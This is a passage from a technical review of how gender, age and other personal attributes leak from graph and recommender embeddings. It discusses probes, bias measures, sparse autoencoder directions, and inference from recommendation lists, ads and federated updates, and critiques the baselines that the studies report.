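For gender, the closest evidence from links between people comes from social networks. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar, 2020) studied one graph of 4,039 Facebook users linked by friendship and another of 7,624 Asian Last.fm users who followed each other. It embedded the users with DeepWalk and Node2Vec, which take many random walks through a graph and give similar vectors to people who often appear close together on a walk. It then used three kinds of classifier to predict gender on Facebook (three categories) and location on Last.fm (18 categories). The table gives the range of F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

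| Attribute | DeepWalk | Node2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (Facebook) | 0.57–0.59 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Location (Last.fm) | 0.61–0.65 | 0.80–0.83 |

Location was easier to predict than gender despite having six times as many categories, which fits the idea that links reveal the attributes by which people group themselves. The gender result is hard to judge because Duddu and colleagues give no baseline. If about 60% of the users belonged to one gender, always guessing that gender could produce a similar score, depending on how the F1 score is averaged across categories.

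The same paper also uses the citation graphs Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, but for attacks that test whether a paper was in the training data or whether two papers are linked. These attacks don't measure attribute leakage.

### Subjects of papers in CiteSeer, PubMed and Cora

In *Information Obfuscation of Graph Neural Networks*, Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested citation graphs, using each paper's subject class as a stand-in for a protected attribute. CiteSeer has 3,327 papers in six classes, and PubMed has 19,717 papers on diabetes in three classes. They trained graph neural networks to predict links, with a defence meant to hide the class, and reported scores only with the defence on. At the weakest defence setting, an attacker predicting the class still reached a macro-F1 (the average F1 score across classes) of 0.789 on CiteSeer and 0.800 on PubMed. Without any defence, the scores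 would presumably have been at least as high.

These numbers are weak evidence about citation structure because the networks also received the words in each paper, from a vocabulary of 3,703 words for CiteSeer and 500 for PubMed. A classifier could identify many subjects from the words alone. The attacker also combined information from neighbouring papers, which makes it stronger than the probes described earlier. Liao and colleagues considered Cora too small to have practical implications, so they left it out of their main results and included it only in plots of the defence's effect.

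### Entity types in Freebase and communities on Reddit

The highest scores come from FB15k-237, a set of about 15,000 entities taken from Freebase, a general knowledge graph. Bose and Hamilton trained vectors of 20 numbers with TransD, a relative of TransE that adjusts an entity's vector for each relation. They used the three most common type labels, such as "award nominee", as stand-ins for protected attributes. A four-layer neural network predicted from the vectors whether an entity had each label, with AUCs of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98, compared with 0.712 for their gender probe on MovieLens-1M.

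Type labels are especially easy to recover. An entity that appears in triples about award nominations is usually a nominee, so its label can usually be inferred from the graph even when it is missing. Bose and Hamilton call the test "semi-synthetic" and presume that the types are very relevant to predicting links. The AUCs show that vectors can preserve a withheld label almost perfectly, but only when the training data strongly implies it.

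Liao and colleagues also used FB15k-237, with a different kind of model and no defence, and their attacker reached a macro-F1 of 0.682 for entity attributes. This is compatible with Bose and Hamilton's AUCs above 0.97, because macro-F1 gives a rare label as much weight as a common one, while Bose and Hamilton chose only the three most common labels. Results also depend heavily on the label within a single graph. On WN18RR, a graph of word meanings, the attacker scored 0.822 for part of speech and 0.208 for word sense.

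For Reddit, Bose and Hamilton linked about 366,000 users to the communities where they had commented in November 2017. Reddit publishes no personal attributes, so they picked ten popular communities at random and treated whether a user had commented in each one as a yes-or-no attribute.

These attributes are links in the graph. The test is described as an extreme case in which the model should ignore particular links in its own input. A probe that succeeds here shows mainly that the vectors retain links the model learned to reproduce, which is not leakage as defined for gender and age. The setting is still relevant to privacy, because a record of commenting in a community about an illness or a religion may be more sensitive than anything on a MovieLens form.

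### Gender in a graph of real people

Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, come closest to testing for a withheld personal attribute in a general knowledge graph. They used data about Americans from DBpedia, a graph that volunteers extract from Wikipedia and related projects. Their first sample had about 10 million triples, but roughly half were links with little meaning, such as one page pointing to another. They removed the most common of these links, along with very rare relations, which left about 2 million triples.

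DBpedia can contain explicit triples for a person's gender, and a model trained on those triples will encode it. TransE, for example, pushes men towards one point and women towards another, because people of the same gender share the same relation and tail entity. Arduini and colleagues chose TransH and TransD for their tests because these models let a person have a different position for each relation, so two people of the same gender need not be close together under every relation.

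They then deleted the gender triples from the graph, but the vectors still captured gender. They conclude that deleting the explicit relation is not enough, because gender is embedded in the structure of the whole graph.

This supports the MovieLens results with a different kind of data, but the comparison has limits. Unlike film ratings, a graph drawn from Wikipedia may contain facts that nearly reveal a person's gender, such as membership of a women's football team. The people in DBpedia are also public figures with unusually detailed records, and the paper is presented as work in progress.

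### Fisher's measure of bias between gender and professions

In *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) asked whether embeddings associate professions with men or women. They trained 200-dimensional embeddings on Wikidata, the knowledge graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia.

Comparing individuals did not work as a way to measure gender bias. Subtracting Michelle Obama's score for each profession from Barack Obama's ranked "ballet dancer" among the most male professions and "military commander" among the most female, although Wikidata listed 1,077 men and no women as military commanders. Using Donald and Melania Trump instead gave almost entirely different lists.

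They therefore compared each person with a slightly altered version of the same person:

1. Calculate m = S(person, gender, male) − S(person, gender, female).
2. Move the person's vector a small step α in the direction that increases m.
3. Record how much the person's score for a profession, such as banker, changes.
4. Average the change over everyone in the graph.

A positive result means that making people "more male", by the model's own standard, makes it rate them as more likely to be bankers.

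The calculation simplifies for the version of TransE they used, which scores a triple as S(h, r, t) = (h + r) · t, where the dot means multiplying position by position and adding up. Moving a person's vector changes it by α(male − female), so the bias score for a profession is

b = α (male − female) · profession

The person's own vector cancels out, so the result is the same for everyone. For example, if "male" is (0.8, 0.1) and "female" is (−0.6, 0.3), the difference is (1.4, −0.2). If "banker" is (0.5, 0.2), its dot product with this difference is 0.70 − 0.04 = 0.66, so it counts as a male profession. If "nurse" is (−0.4, 0.6), the dot product is −0.68, so it counts as a female one.

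The Wikidata results include these professions:

| Profession | Leans towards | Score | Men listed | Women listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | Men | 0.121 | 6,664 | 280 |
| Engineer | Men | 0.103 | 27,333 | 1,124 |
| Priest | Men | 0.089 | 21,781 | 270 |
| Homekeeper | Women | 0.120 | 1 | 322 |
| Activist | Women | 0.110 | 1,344 | 2,102 |
| Nurse | Women | 0.108 | 212 | 1,896 |

The scores mostly follow the counts, but "banker" has a higher male score than "priest", even though a larger share of the priests are men. "Activist" also has a slightly higher female score than "nurse", although 61% of the activists and 90% of the nurses are women. Fisher and colleagues say that the connections in the graph make such differences hard to explain. *Diversity matters* (2023) later used the same measure to rank occupations in Wikidata.

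This kind of bias is different from leakage because Wikidata records people's genders and the model trains on those triples, so there is no withheld attribute to recover. The measure shows how the model connects gender to professions, while a probe tests whether a person's gender can be predicted from their vector.

Vectors can encode gender without producing biased profession scores, and the reverse can also happen. If men and women in a graph had the same mix of professions, people's vectors could still encode their stated genders perfectly while every profession had a bias score near zero. In the *EXTRACT* film experiment, a probe found gender in the users' vectors, but Fisher's measure could not be applied. It requires moving a person's vector towards a "male" or "female" vector, and a model trained without gender data has neither.

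## Finding attribute directions inside the vectors

Researchers who know some users' genders can compute a single direction that separates men from women in the vector space, so they don't need the "male" and "female" vectors that Fisher's measure requires. They can then measure how far along this direction any user, film or podcast lies. Without labels, they can use a sparse autoencoder to search for meaningful directions, then work out what each one represents.

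### Turning two groups into one direction

The simplest direction is the difference between the two groups' average vectors:

v = mean vector of women − mean vector of men

If women average (0.5, 0.2) and men average (−0.1, −0.6), then v is (0.6, 0.8). Because v has length 1, the projection of another vector onto it is the dot product of the two. This is 0.54 + 0.24 = 0.78 for a true crime podcast at (0.9, 0.3) and −0.62 for a sports podcast at (−0.5, −0.4). The first podcast leans towards the women's side of this space and the second towards the men's, even though podcasts have no gender.

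Many recommenders score an item by multiplying its vector with the user's in this way. In such a system, the projection is exactly the podcast's average score for women minus its average score for men. The true crime podcast averages 0.51 for women and −0.27 for men, a difference of 0.78.

The weights of a linear probe give another direction, at right angles to the probe's boundary between "man" and "woman". This direction can differ a good deal from the difference between the men's and women's averages. Suppose the averages are 1 apart on each of two coordinates, but the standard deviation within each gender is 1 on the first coordinate and 4 on the second. The difference between the averages gives both coordinates equal weight, and guessing gender from it is right for 60% of people. A well-trained probe gives little weight to the noisier second coordinate and is right for 70%.

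### Spotify's podcast recommender

Beattie and colleagues tried both methods on a neural network that picks candidate podcasts for Spotify users. They trained it once with each user's gender as an input and once without, then examined the vectors of 9,500 women, 9,500 men and 31,181 English-language podcasts. To look for gender in the podcast vectors, they compared true crime with sports, because in Spotify's data most true crime listeners were women and most sports listeners were men.

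Before using a direction, Beattie and colleagues checked that it was related to gender. Men and women had to differ in their cosine similarity to it, and users' similarities to it had to differ both from their similarities to a random vector and from random vectors' similarities to it. One candidate, found with a method used on word embeddings, failed. The method takes natural pairs such as "he" and "she" and finds the main direction in which the two words of each pair differ. Users don't come in pairs, so they matched men and women at random. The resulting direction had almost nothing in common with the other candidates (cosine similarities of 0.01 to 0.11), probably because two random people differ far more in personal taste than in anything related to gender.

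They also scored each podcast without choosing a direction first:

association = average cosine with women's vectors − average cosine with men's vectors

This is the same calculation as scaling every vector to length 1 and then projecting onto the difference between averages. The table shows what changed when gender was dropped from training.

| Measurement | Trained with gender | Trained without gender |
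|---|---|---|
| Gender predicted from the user's vector | 99.3% | 82–83% |
| Gender predicted from the user's top three podcasts | 83.2% | 82.9% |
| True crime minus sports, summed association | 612 | 481 |
| True crime minus sports, in standard deviations | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| True crime minus sports, mean cosine with difference of averages | 0.372 | 0.338 |
| True crime minus sports, mean cosine with probe's direction | 0.274 | 0.323 |

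When gender was an input, the user vectors reproduced the label almost exactly. Without it, a linear classifier still predicted gender correctly for about 83% of users, against a baseline of 50%. This is more leakage than in any of the film recommenders, perhaps because podcast listening is more divided by gender than film watching.

The second row hardly changed. Its input was the average vector of three podcasts, and podcasts never had a gender column to delete. Any gender information in their vectors comes from who listens to them.

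It is less clear whether dropping gender brought the two genres closer together. The summed association fell by about a fifth, and Beattie and colleagues conclude that removing gender reduced the bias without eliminating it. But relative to how much podcasts vary, the gap between the genres stayed almost the same, shrinking along the difference between averages and growing along the probe's direction. An auditor who reported only one of these figures could have argued for either conclusion, depending on the figure.

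Projection also works better for ranking podcasts than for sorting them into two groups. The classifier trained on users without the gender input labelled nearly all podcasts with a strongly female audience "female", but only about half of those with a 60% male audience "male". The cutoff that suits users may not suit podcasts, because podcast vectors may be centred somewhere else.

The study treats gender as two groups and covers one company's private system. Beattie's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation Algorithms*, extends the measurements to users' age, which has more than two groups.

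### Does the recommender use the direction?

A gender direction v in the user vectors affects recommendations only if items differ along it. As in Fisher's measure, moving a user by a step α along v changes the score of item t by α (v · t), provided the system scores items by the dot product of user and item vectors. If v · t were the same for every item, every score would change by the same amount and the ranking would not change. A probe could then predict gender perfectly from the user vectors even though the gender information in them had no effect on recommendations.

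Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, compared leakage in the vectors with differences in the recommended lists, using MovieLens-1M and synthetic data. Training a model to hide demographics in its vectors made the lists for the two groups more alike. But the amount of leakage was a poor predictor of which of several models gave the groups the most similar lists, so an auditor who cares about recommendations has to test the lists too.

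A more direct test is to change a user's vector along one direction, leave the rest unchanged and see what the system recommends. But moving a user's vector along v changes many tastes at once, because v contains every average difference between men and women, from romance to action films. To change something narrower, researchers first need to split the vector into smaller parts.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

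A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild vectors from a few ingredients. In the version Kozaczuk and colleagues use, an encoder turns a user's vector u into a list of activations w, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation û:

w = ReLU(W_enc u + b)

û = W_dec w

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the decoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by its activation. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary, and each activation belongs to one unit of the network. Training minimises

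L = ‖û − u‖² + λ Σ w_j

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is a sparsity penalty for using many directions at once.

Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the vector is (1.2, 1.6). The network could rebuild the vector exactly from the first two directions, with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with an activation of 2. The penalty is 2.8λ with two directions and 2λ with one, so training favours the single direction. If many users have vectors along (0.6, 0.8), perhaps because they share a taste for horror films, giving that taste its own direction lowers the penalty. A dictionary can hold more directions than the vector has coordinates, so they needn't be at right angles to one another.

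Some sparse autoencoders keep only the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) test both this method and the sparsity penalty. They insert the autoencoder into the middle of a working recommender, label its units using information about the items, and increase the activation of a unit such as "love stories" to get more recommendations of that kind. They found that some recommenders tolerate the insertion better than others.

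### What the directions turn out to mean

Training produces numbered units that still need names. To name them, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, gave a language model the items that activated each unit most and asked for a common theme. Their vectors for MovieLens-1M had 20 numbers, which they split into 22 units. They also added a term to the loss to keep the recommender's predicted scores close to the originals.

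Arviv and colleagues then checked the units' names against the dataset's genre labels. With matrix factorisation, the 50 films that most activated the "comedy" unit were all comedies, and the "horror" and "sci-fi" units matched their genres equally well. For the "crime" unit, only 52% of the top films were crime films. Other units corresponded to a decade or a film's popularity, but the paper reports none that corresponds to a demographic group.

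Kozaczuk and colleagues name units by comparing users instead of items. Their MovieLens vectors have 256 numbers, and their dictionary has 1,024 directions, of which about 80 are active for a typical user. For each unit, they give a language model summaries of the viewing histories of ten users who activate the unit strongly and ten who don't activate it at all. The model outputs a description of the difference and a confidence score. The researchers discard names that score below 0.6, which removes about a third of the units on MovieLens.

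The published names for the MovieLens units describe films, such as "1990s B-grade sci-fi action", rather than anyone's gender, age or occupation. But the language model was instructed to identify a pattern of taste, so a unit could still follow a demographic group without its name showing it. A unit active mostly for women would probably be named after the films those women watched.

The test on 14 demographic labels described earlier is better evidence. The average AUC was low, but the highest-ranked users were about twice as likely as an average user to belong to the target group, compared with 1.3 times as likely for a method that compared the query with film titles. Demographic information therefore seems to be spread over several taste units. A simpler method, which represents users by their similarity to cluster centres, also beat the title comparison, so the result doesn't depend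 on the sparse autoencoder.

The purchases in the second dataset, which contains the Amazon orders of 5,027 Americans, were more revealing. Some of these people had reported life events in a survey. Kozaczuk and colleagues instructed the language model to describe what kind of people or households the purchases suggest. They then searched the named units for new parents and for people who had moved house, and for each group selected as many top-ranked users as the group had members. Averaged over the two searches, these users were 5.3 times as likely as others in the survey to have reported the event.

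Since 21.5% of people had moved, the figure for that search can't exceed 4.65. The figure for new parents must therefore have been at least 5.9, so at least 30% of the 226 top-ranked users were new parents, compared with 5% of everyone surveyed. The researchers could run the search without labeling any new parents and needed the labels only to check its results.

### Changing the mix of women's and men's fashion

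In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) found sparse autoencoder units linked to gender and tested whether changing them affects recommendations. They trained a matrix factorisation model on Amazon Fashion, a dataset of ratings for clothing, shoes and jewellery, which gave each of about 182,000 items a vector of 20 numbers. The autoencoder then split these vectors into 50 units. In its nested design, the first five units have to rebuild the vector on their own, then the first ten, and so on, so early units tend to capture broad themes and later ones finer details.

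Alfasi and colleagues used a language model to label each unit from the names and categories of the 25 items that activated it most. Based on these labels, they picked six units associated with women's clothing, lingerie, dresses and footwear. They then multiplied the activations of those units by 1.5 or by 0.5 and recalculated the top 50 recommendations for 50 users.

| Six units | Women's items | Men's items | Overlap with original list |
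|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53% | 31% | 100% |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 54% | 30% | 97% |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | 52% | 32% | 97% |

Both changes moved the mix in the expected direction, and turning the units down made bras and lingerie less common in the lists. But the shares changed by only one percentage point, which is half an item per user in a list of 50 recommendations, and the true change could be smaller because the shares are rounded. Larger multipliers, from 2 to 16, gradually increased the share of women's items.

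Alfasi and colleagues call this causal evidence that the units encode gender-related preferences. They don't report the effect of scaling six other randomly chosen units by the same amount, so it is hard to tell how much of a one-point shift is specific to these six. They also describe scaling the units in each user's vector, although the autoencoder learned its directions from item vectors, which may be distributed differently.

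"Women's" here is a shop's product category. The experiment used no record of any user's gender, so it can't show that the vectors leak gender. A man who buys dresses for his daughter and a woman who buys them for herself could activate the same units. A test for leakage would have to compare the activations of users whose gender is known.

In *From Insight to Intervention*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) make such a comparison, though for popularity rather than gender. They created one set of artificial users who had seen only very popular items and another who had seen only obscure ones, and fed both into a recommender with a sparse autoencoder attached. For each unit they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two sets' average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation. They then adjusted the units with the largest differences, each in proportion to its d and its normal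 variation. On MovieLens-1M and two other datasets, this gave less popular items more exposure with little loss of accuracy.

An auditor could calculate d for gender from real men and women who had disclosed their gender. Made-up profiles would be risky, because a "typical woman" who watches only romances would reveal which units respond to the auditor's stereotype rather than to gender.

### Random directions and misleading names

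Sparse autoencoders are attractive for audits because they can search for directions without attribute labels. A company that has never asked its customers' gender could still discover that some units respond to lingerie or nappies, and an auditor might notice a sensitive pattern nobody had thought to probe for. Both uses depend on the directions being real features of the vectors and on the names given to them being correct.

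Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cast doubt on the directions. They trained sparse autoencoders on the internal vectors of language models, then trained others in which part of the network kept its random starting values or stayed close to them. The partly random versions did almost as well on the usual tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
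|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions fit the units | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts in a few units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A unit can therefore have a sensible name, and even a predictable effect when changed, without being a direction that the original model uses. In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of four popular types of sparse autoencoder reproduced the vectors fairly well but found only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. A sparse autoencoder could therefore easily miss a direction that matters only to a small group of users.

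Recommender vectors may be an easier case. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 units for every coordinate, while Kozaczuk and colleagues used four on real data and Alfasi and colleagues used 2.5. Kozaczuk and colleagues found that, on their synthetic shoppers, a nearly random dictionary did about as well as a trained one only when they compressed the vectors to very few numbers. They didn't repeat the comparison on MovieLens or the Amazon purchases, where nobody knows the true directions. Alfasi and colleagues didn't compare their units with random ones.

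A language model can give a real direction the wrong name. Kozaczuk and colleagues found units that tracked how many films a person had watched, but the language model had named them after tastes. They found these errors by comparing each unit's users with others who had watched a similar number of films, and then relabelled the units. Such errors can also hide a link to gender on MovieLens-1M, where men rate more films on average. A unit for heavy viewing could pick out more men than women while its name described a taste for some genre.

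One of the six women's units in the fashion study has a similar problem. Its top items were all women's clothing, but their vectors were among the least similar of any unit's, so the label may describe the shop's categories better than it describes what the recommender learned.

The results also depend on which language model names the purchase units. When Kozaczuk and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Llama 3.3 70B, most names stayed similar, but Llama gave nearly all of them a confidence of about 92%, so the confidence filter no longer removed anything. The sparse autoencoder's AUC lead over the cluster-based method on product categories fell from 0.031 to less than 0.01, which shows that part of the lead had come from the naming.

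Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that good names for the directions also create a risk, because anyone who holds the embeddings and the histories of the few users needed for naming can search for sensitive traits in plain language. The same names could help a company find and remove the directions that encode those traits.

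## What can be inferred without seeing the vectors

Nearly all the tests described so far require access to the embeddings, which few people outside a company see. An outsider may see only a list of recommended films. In a federated system, which trains on users' phones, the central server may receive only the updates each phone sends. Researchers have tried to infer gender and age from both recommendation lists and updates, with mixed success.

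### Who sees what

Feng and colleagues distinguish two sources an attacker might use: the model's parameters, which include the embeddings, and its recommendations. In federated training, an attacker might also use the model updates.

| Observer | What they see | Labelled users needed | How an auditor measures the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator, or a team that receives the vectors | User vectors (the operator also has the ratings) | Some users whose attribute is known | A probe on the vectors, tested on other users |
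| The server in federated training | Updates from each phone | Some, unless the phone used the attribute to compute the update | A classifier on the updates, tested on other users |
| An outsider | Recommendations or advertisements | Some, or none if a language model does the guessing | A classifier or language model on the lists, tested on users with known attributes |

An auditor should give each test only the information that the observer would have. An operator can infer gender directly from the ratings, so a probe is a better guide to the risk from a team that receives only the vectors. The labelled users should also resemble the unlabelled ones. If all the labels come from people who filled in a profile, the test may not show how well the guesses would work for people who left it blank.

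### Guessing gender from five or ten films

A company could refuse to answer the query (user 17, has gender, ?) and still reveal the user's gender by answering (user 17, might like, ?). Hayder (2026) tested this in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* with an observer who sees only the recommended films. The recommender was RotatE, which is related to TransE but rotates the user's vector by angles learned for each relation instead of adding the relation's vector to it.

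RotatE produced a list of five or ten films for each user in two datasets, MovieLens-100K and Yahoo Movies, which has about 7,000 users. A second, smaller RotatE model then used each user's list to score "man" and "woman" for that user. Hayder withheld the gender of a random 10% of users, counted how often the correct gender scored higher, and averaged the results over five random selections.

Hayder also tested a simple defence that replaces some of the recommended films with random ones before anyone sees the list. It needs no retraining and works with any recommender that outputs a ranked list. Utility in the table is the recommender's total score for the films shown, divided by its total score for the original list.

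| List | Yahoo: gender correct | Yahoo: utility | MovieLens: gender correct | MovieLens: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five recommended films | 70% | 1.00 | 63% | 1.00 |
| Two recommended, three random | 65% | 0.61 | 61% | 0.71 |
| Five random films | 52% | 0.32 | 53% | 0.51 |
| Ten recommended films | 71% | 1.00 | 71% | 1.00 |
| Five recommended, five random | 68% | 0.68 | 60% | 0.77 |
| Ten random films | 51% | 0.34 | 52% | 0.52 |

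On Yahoo, replacing three of the five films lowered the observer's accuracy from 70% to 65% and utility to 61% of the original. A random list keeps 32% of the utility. The defence removed 57% of the utility above that baseline but only 28% of the observer's advantage over random lists, so the two films that were kept still reveal a good deal.

The trade-off looks better for lists of ten films on MovieLens, where replacing half the list with random films removed 58% of the advantage and 48% of the utility. But each of those tests covered only about 94 people, and accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points between runs. Hayder adds that the utility score may undervalue the random films, because some could suit a user's wider interests.

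Each test used one list per user. If a system drew new random films on every visit, someone who saw several lists could probably tell which films were real recommendations, because those would keep appearing.

Hayder compares the results with a baseline of about 50%, which is right only if half the test users were women, and the paper doesn't give their gender mix. If about 72% were men, as is usual in MovieLens data, always guessing "man" would match the best result. The low scores on random lists don't rule out this kind of guessing, because recommenders favour popular films. If those films have mostly male audiences, the second model could answer "man" for nearly everyone and be right about 70% of the time without telling men from women. Balanced accuracy would have shown whether this happened, because a model that always answers "man" scores only 50% on it.

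The recommender may also have been trained on some users' genders, since Hayder chose RotatE partly because the graph links users to demographic attributes as well as films. If so, some of the signal would come from the recorded genders rather than from taste. Hayder calls the work preliminary. It covers one attribute and one type of recommender, and leaves the case of an observer who also knows a user's viewing history to future work.

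### What extra access adds

*Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports higher figures for MovieLens-1M: 76.4% for gender, 46.5% for age in seven bands and 21.4% for occupation in 21 categories. These are the best results of an analyst who had not only the recommendation lists but also the film titles, the viewing histories of 90% of the other users and the attributes of 90% of them.

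Zhang and Liu also tested analysts with less access. All of them saw 20 films that LightGCN had recommended to each user. The ranges below cover shares of labelled users from 10% to 90% and use the best classifier at each level.

| What the analyst has | Gender | Age | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always names the largest group) | 72% | 35% | 13% |
| Lists only | 68–71% | 33–35% | 12–13% |
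| Lists and the recommender's film vectors | 73–74% | 35–37% | 13–17% |
| Lists and film titles | 73–74% | 35–41% | 13–17% |
| Lists, titles and other users' histories | 75–76% | 37–47% | 15–21% |

With the lists alone, the analyst did no better than always guessing the largest group. Titles probably help because they let a classifier treat similar films alike. Viewing histories help further because the analyst can train a substitute recommender on them and use its film vectors. With only 10% of the histories and 10% of the labels, the analyst still scored 75% on gender.

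However, accuracy alone misses some of what the lists reveal about gender. The best classifier using only the lists also had an F1 score of 0.64, but Zhang and Liu don't specify which kind of F1 they used. If it is the macro-average, which counts men and women equally, always guessing "man" would score only 0.42. A classifier that is right about 78% of men and half of women would have an accuracy of 70% and a macro-F1 of 0.64, much like theirs. Its balanced accuracy would be 64%, so the lists would contain a real signal, though a weaker one than the 71% that Yu and colleagues found in LightGCN's vectors. If the F1 is weighted by group size instead, always guessing "man" would score 0.60, and the evidence for a signal is weak.

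Zhang and Liu tried a gentler version of Hayder's defence, replacing some films with others from the same category. This barely reduced the accuracy of inferring gender, from 75.2% to 74.9%, or age, from 37.1% to 36.9%. A list of romances still contains only romances after such a swap, so the taste that correlates with gender remains.

### The weak signal found in 2022

Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022), in *Gender In Gender Out*, also tried to infer attributes from recommendation lists alone. Their recommender was a factorisation machine, an extension of matrix factorisation that can use extra facts about users. A logistic regression given the 50 films recommended to each user in MovieLens-1M predicted gender with a macro-F1 of 0.496, against 0.419 for always guessing "man". Slokom and colleagues call this a weak but consistent signal. Giving the recommender each user's gender during training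 raised the score only to 0.502.

Even a weak gender signal is doubtful, because the baseline of 0.419 is easy to beat. Guessing "man" for a random 72% of users and "woman" for the rest, without looking at the lists, would give a macro-F1 of about 0.50. The classifier may still have found something if it rarely answered "woman", since random guesses with equally few "woman" answers would score lower. The evidence is firmer for age and occupation, where the classifier scored 0.234 and 0.089, while random guesses in the right proportions would score about 0.14 and 0.05.

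The choice of measure accounts for little of the difference from Hayder's results. A classifier that was right about 70% of men and 70% of women would still have a macro-F1 of 0.67 on this gender mix. The type of classifier probably matters more. On identical lists, Zhang and Liu got an F1 of 0.51 with a decision tree, 0.57 with a nearest-neighbour method and 0.64 with a neural network. The recommenders and list lengths also differed, and no study has changed these one at a time.

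Recommendation lists are hard for a classifier to learn from because most films appear in only a few of them, and a rare film can seem typical of one gender by chance. Vassøy and colleagues therefore tried a much simpler method alongside a neural network. They calculated women's share of each film's audience, then took the median share across each user's recommended films. If the shares for five films are 45%, 38%, 33%, 30% and 12%, the user's value is 33%. Ranking users by this value gives an AUC without training a classifier, but the method requires viewing records from people whose gender is known.

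In synthetic data, the median detected more gender leakage than the neural network when men and women had similar tastes, and less when their tastes differed widely. Vassøy and colleagues advise trusting whichever method gives the higher AUC. An auditor who follows this advice should choose the method on one group of users and report its score on another, because the highest of several scores may be high partly by chance.

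### Inferring gender from advertisements

Observers without labelled users can ask a language model to guess people's attributes. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, did this with about 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advertisement, summarised each browsing session and then guessed the person's attributes from all the summaries. It guessed gender correctly for 75% of people, or 76% when the prompt included Australian context.

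The paper's simplest baseline for gender always guesses "woman", the majority in the Australian census, and is right for only 36% of the volunteers. Always guessing "man" would have been right for 64%, and the model was 11 to 13 points more accurate than that. For age, the model chose the right one of seven bands for 41% of people and was off by less than one band on average.

Guesses based on whole histories were much more accurate than guesses from single sessions, which were right about gender only 59% of the time. On a sample of 100 sessions, the newer GPT-5 scored 76% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 60%, while human annotators averaged 74%. The figures for whole histories come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they probably understate what a current model could do.

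Advertisements differ from film recommendations because Facebook may use the gender and age that people enter in their profiles to choose which ones to show. The experiment therefore measures what an onlooker can learn, but not how much of it Facebook's system had inferred from behaviour. The participants were also volunteers using desktop browsers, so the results may not apply to people who use only a phone.

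### What a federated server can learn

In federated training, each phone downloads the shared model, trains it on its owner's ratings and sends back the changes, which the server averages. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) describes a common assumption that the server can access the changes to the item vectors and settings such as the learning rate, but not the user's own vector or ratings. The changes can still be informative, because a phone alters the vectors of the films it trains on, including those its owner has rated.

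Zhang, Yuan and Yin (2022), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks*, were the first to try to infer attributes from the updates that users send to the server in a federated recommender. They assumed that the server knew the gender and age of 10% of users and trained a neural network on those users' updates. On MovieLens-1M, the network reached an F1 of 0.684 for gender and 0.522 for age, which was divided into three groups.

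In the main system, however, each phone's model took its owner's gender and age as inputs, and the part that processed them leaked the most. Inference scores were even higher (F1 of 0.709 for gender and 0.579 for age) for a version based on matrix factorisation, which normally uses only ratings, although this version added noise during training. This suggests that ratings alone leave traces of gender and age in the updates. The gender scores are hard to judge because the paper doesn't specify the type of F1. If it is micro-averaged, it equals accuracy, and 0.709 would be slightly below the share of men in the dataset.

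In *FedAU2*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) provide clearer figures. They balanced the genders, trained three federated recommenders on users' interactions and considered two observers: an outsider who obtains the user vectors and a server that sees only updates. The outsider knew the attributes of 20% of users. A probe predicted gender from the MovieLens-1M vectors with a balanced accuracy of 70% to 72%, and age in three groups with 55% to 62%, against 33% for guessing. The gender scores are close to those for ordinary recommenders, so keeping the ratings on the phone did little to keep gender out of the vectors. In this design the vectors also stay on the phone, so the risk arises only if someone obtains them.

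The server's results come from a more unusual set-up, in which each phone also trained a small classifier to predict its owner's gender, using the true label. This was part of an attempt to remove gender from the vectors. Because the classifier changes differently depending on the correct answer, the server could infer gender from these changes with up to 90% accuracy, without needing any labelled users. Extra noise inside the classifier reduced this to 58%. The 90% result shows that a privacy measure can create a new leak, which an auditor would miss by testing only the vectors. It doesn't show that ratings leak gender through updates, because the label itself went into the calculation.

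In other applications, having more data on a device can make updates less revealing. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) found that the attack's accuracy fell from 60% to chance when each participant's data grew from 64 records to 256. In that experiment, each record had its own sensitive attribute, and the update blended them all. But every rating on a personal phone comes from the same person, so a longer history would probably make that person's gender easier to infer.

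### Does a leak in the vectors reach the recommendations?

As Bose and Hamilton argued, if a user's vector is independent of gender, so is every score computed from it. The 2023 survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* similarly concludes that vectors without sensitive information should lead to recommendations without it.

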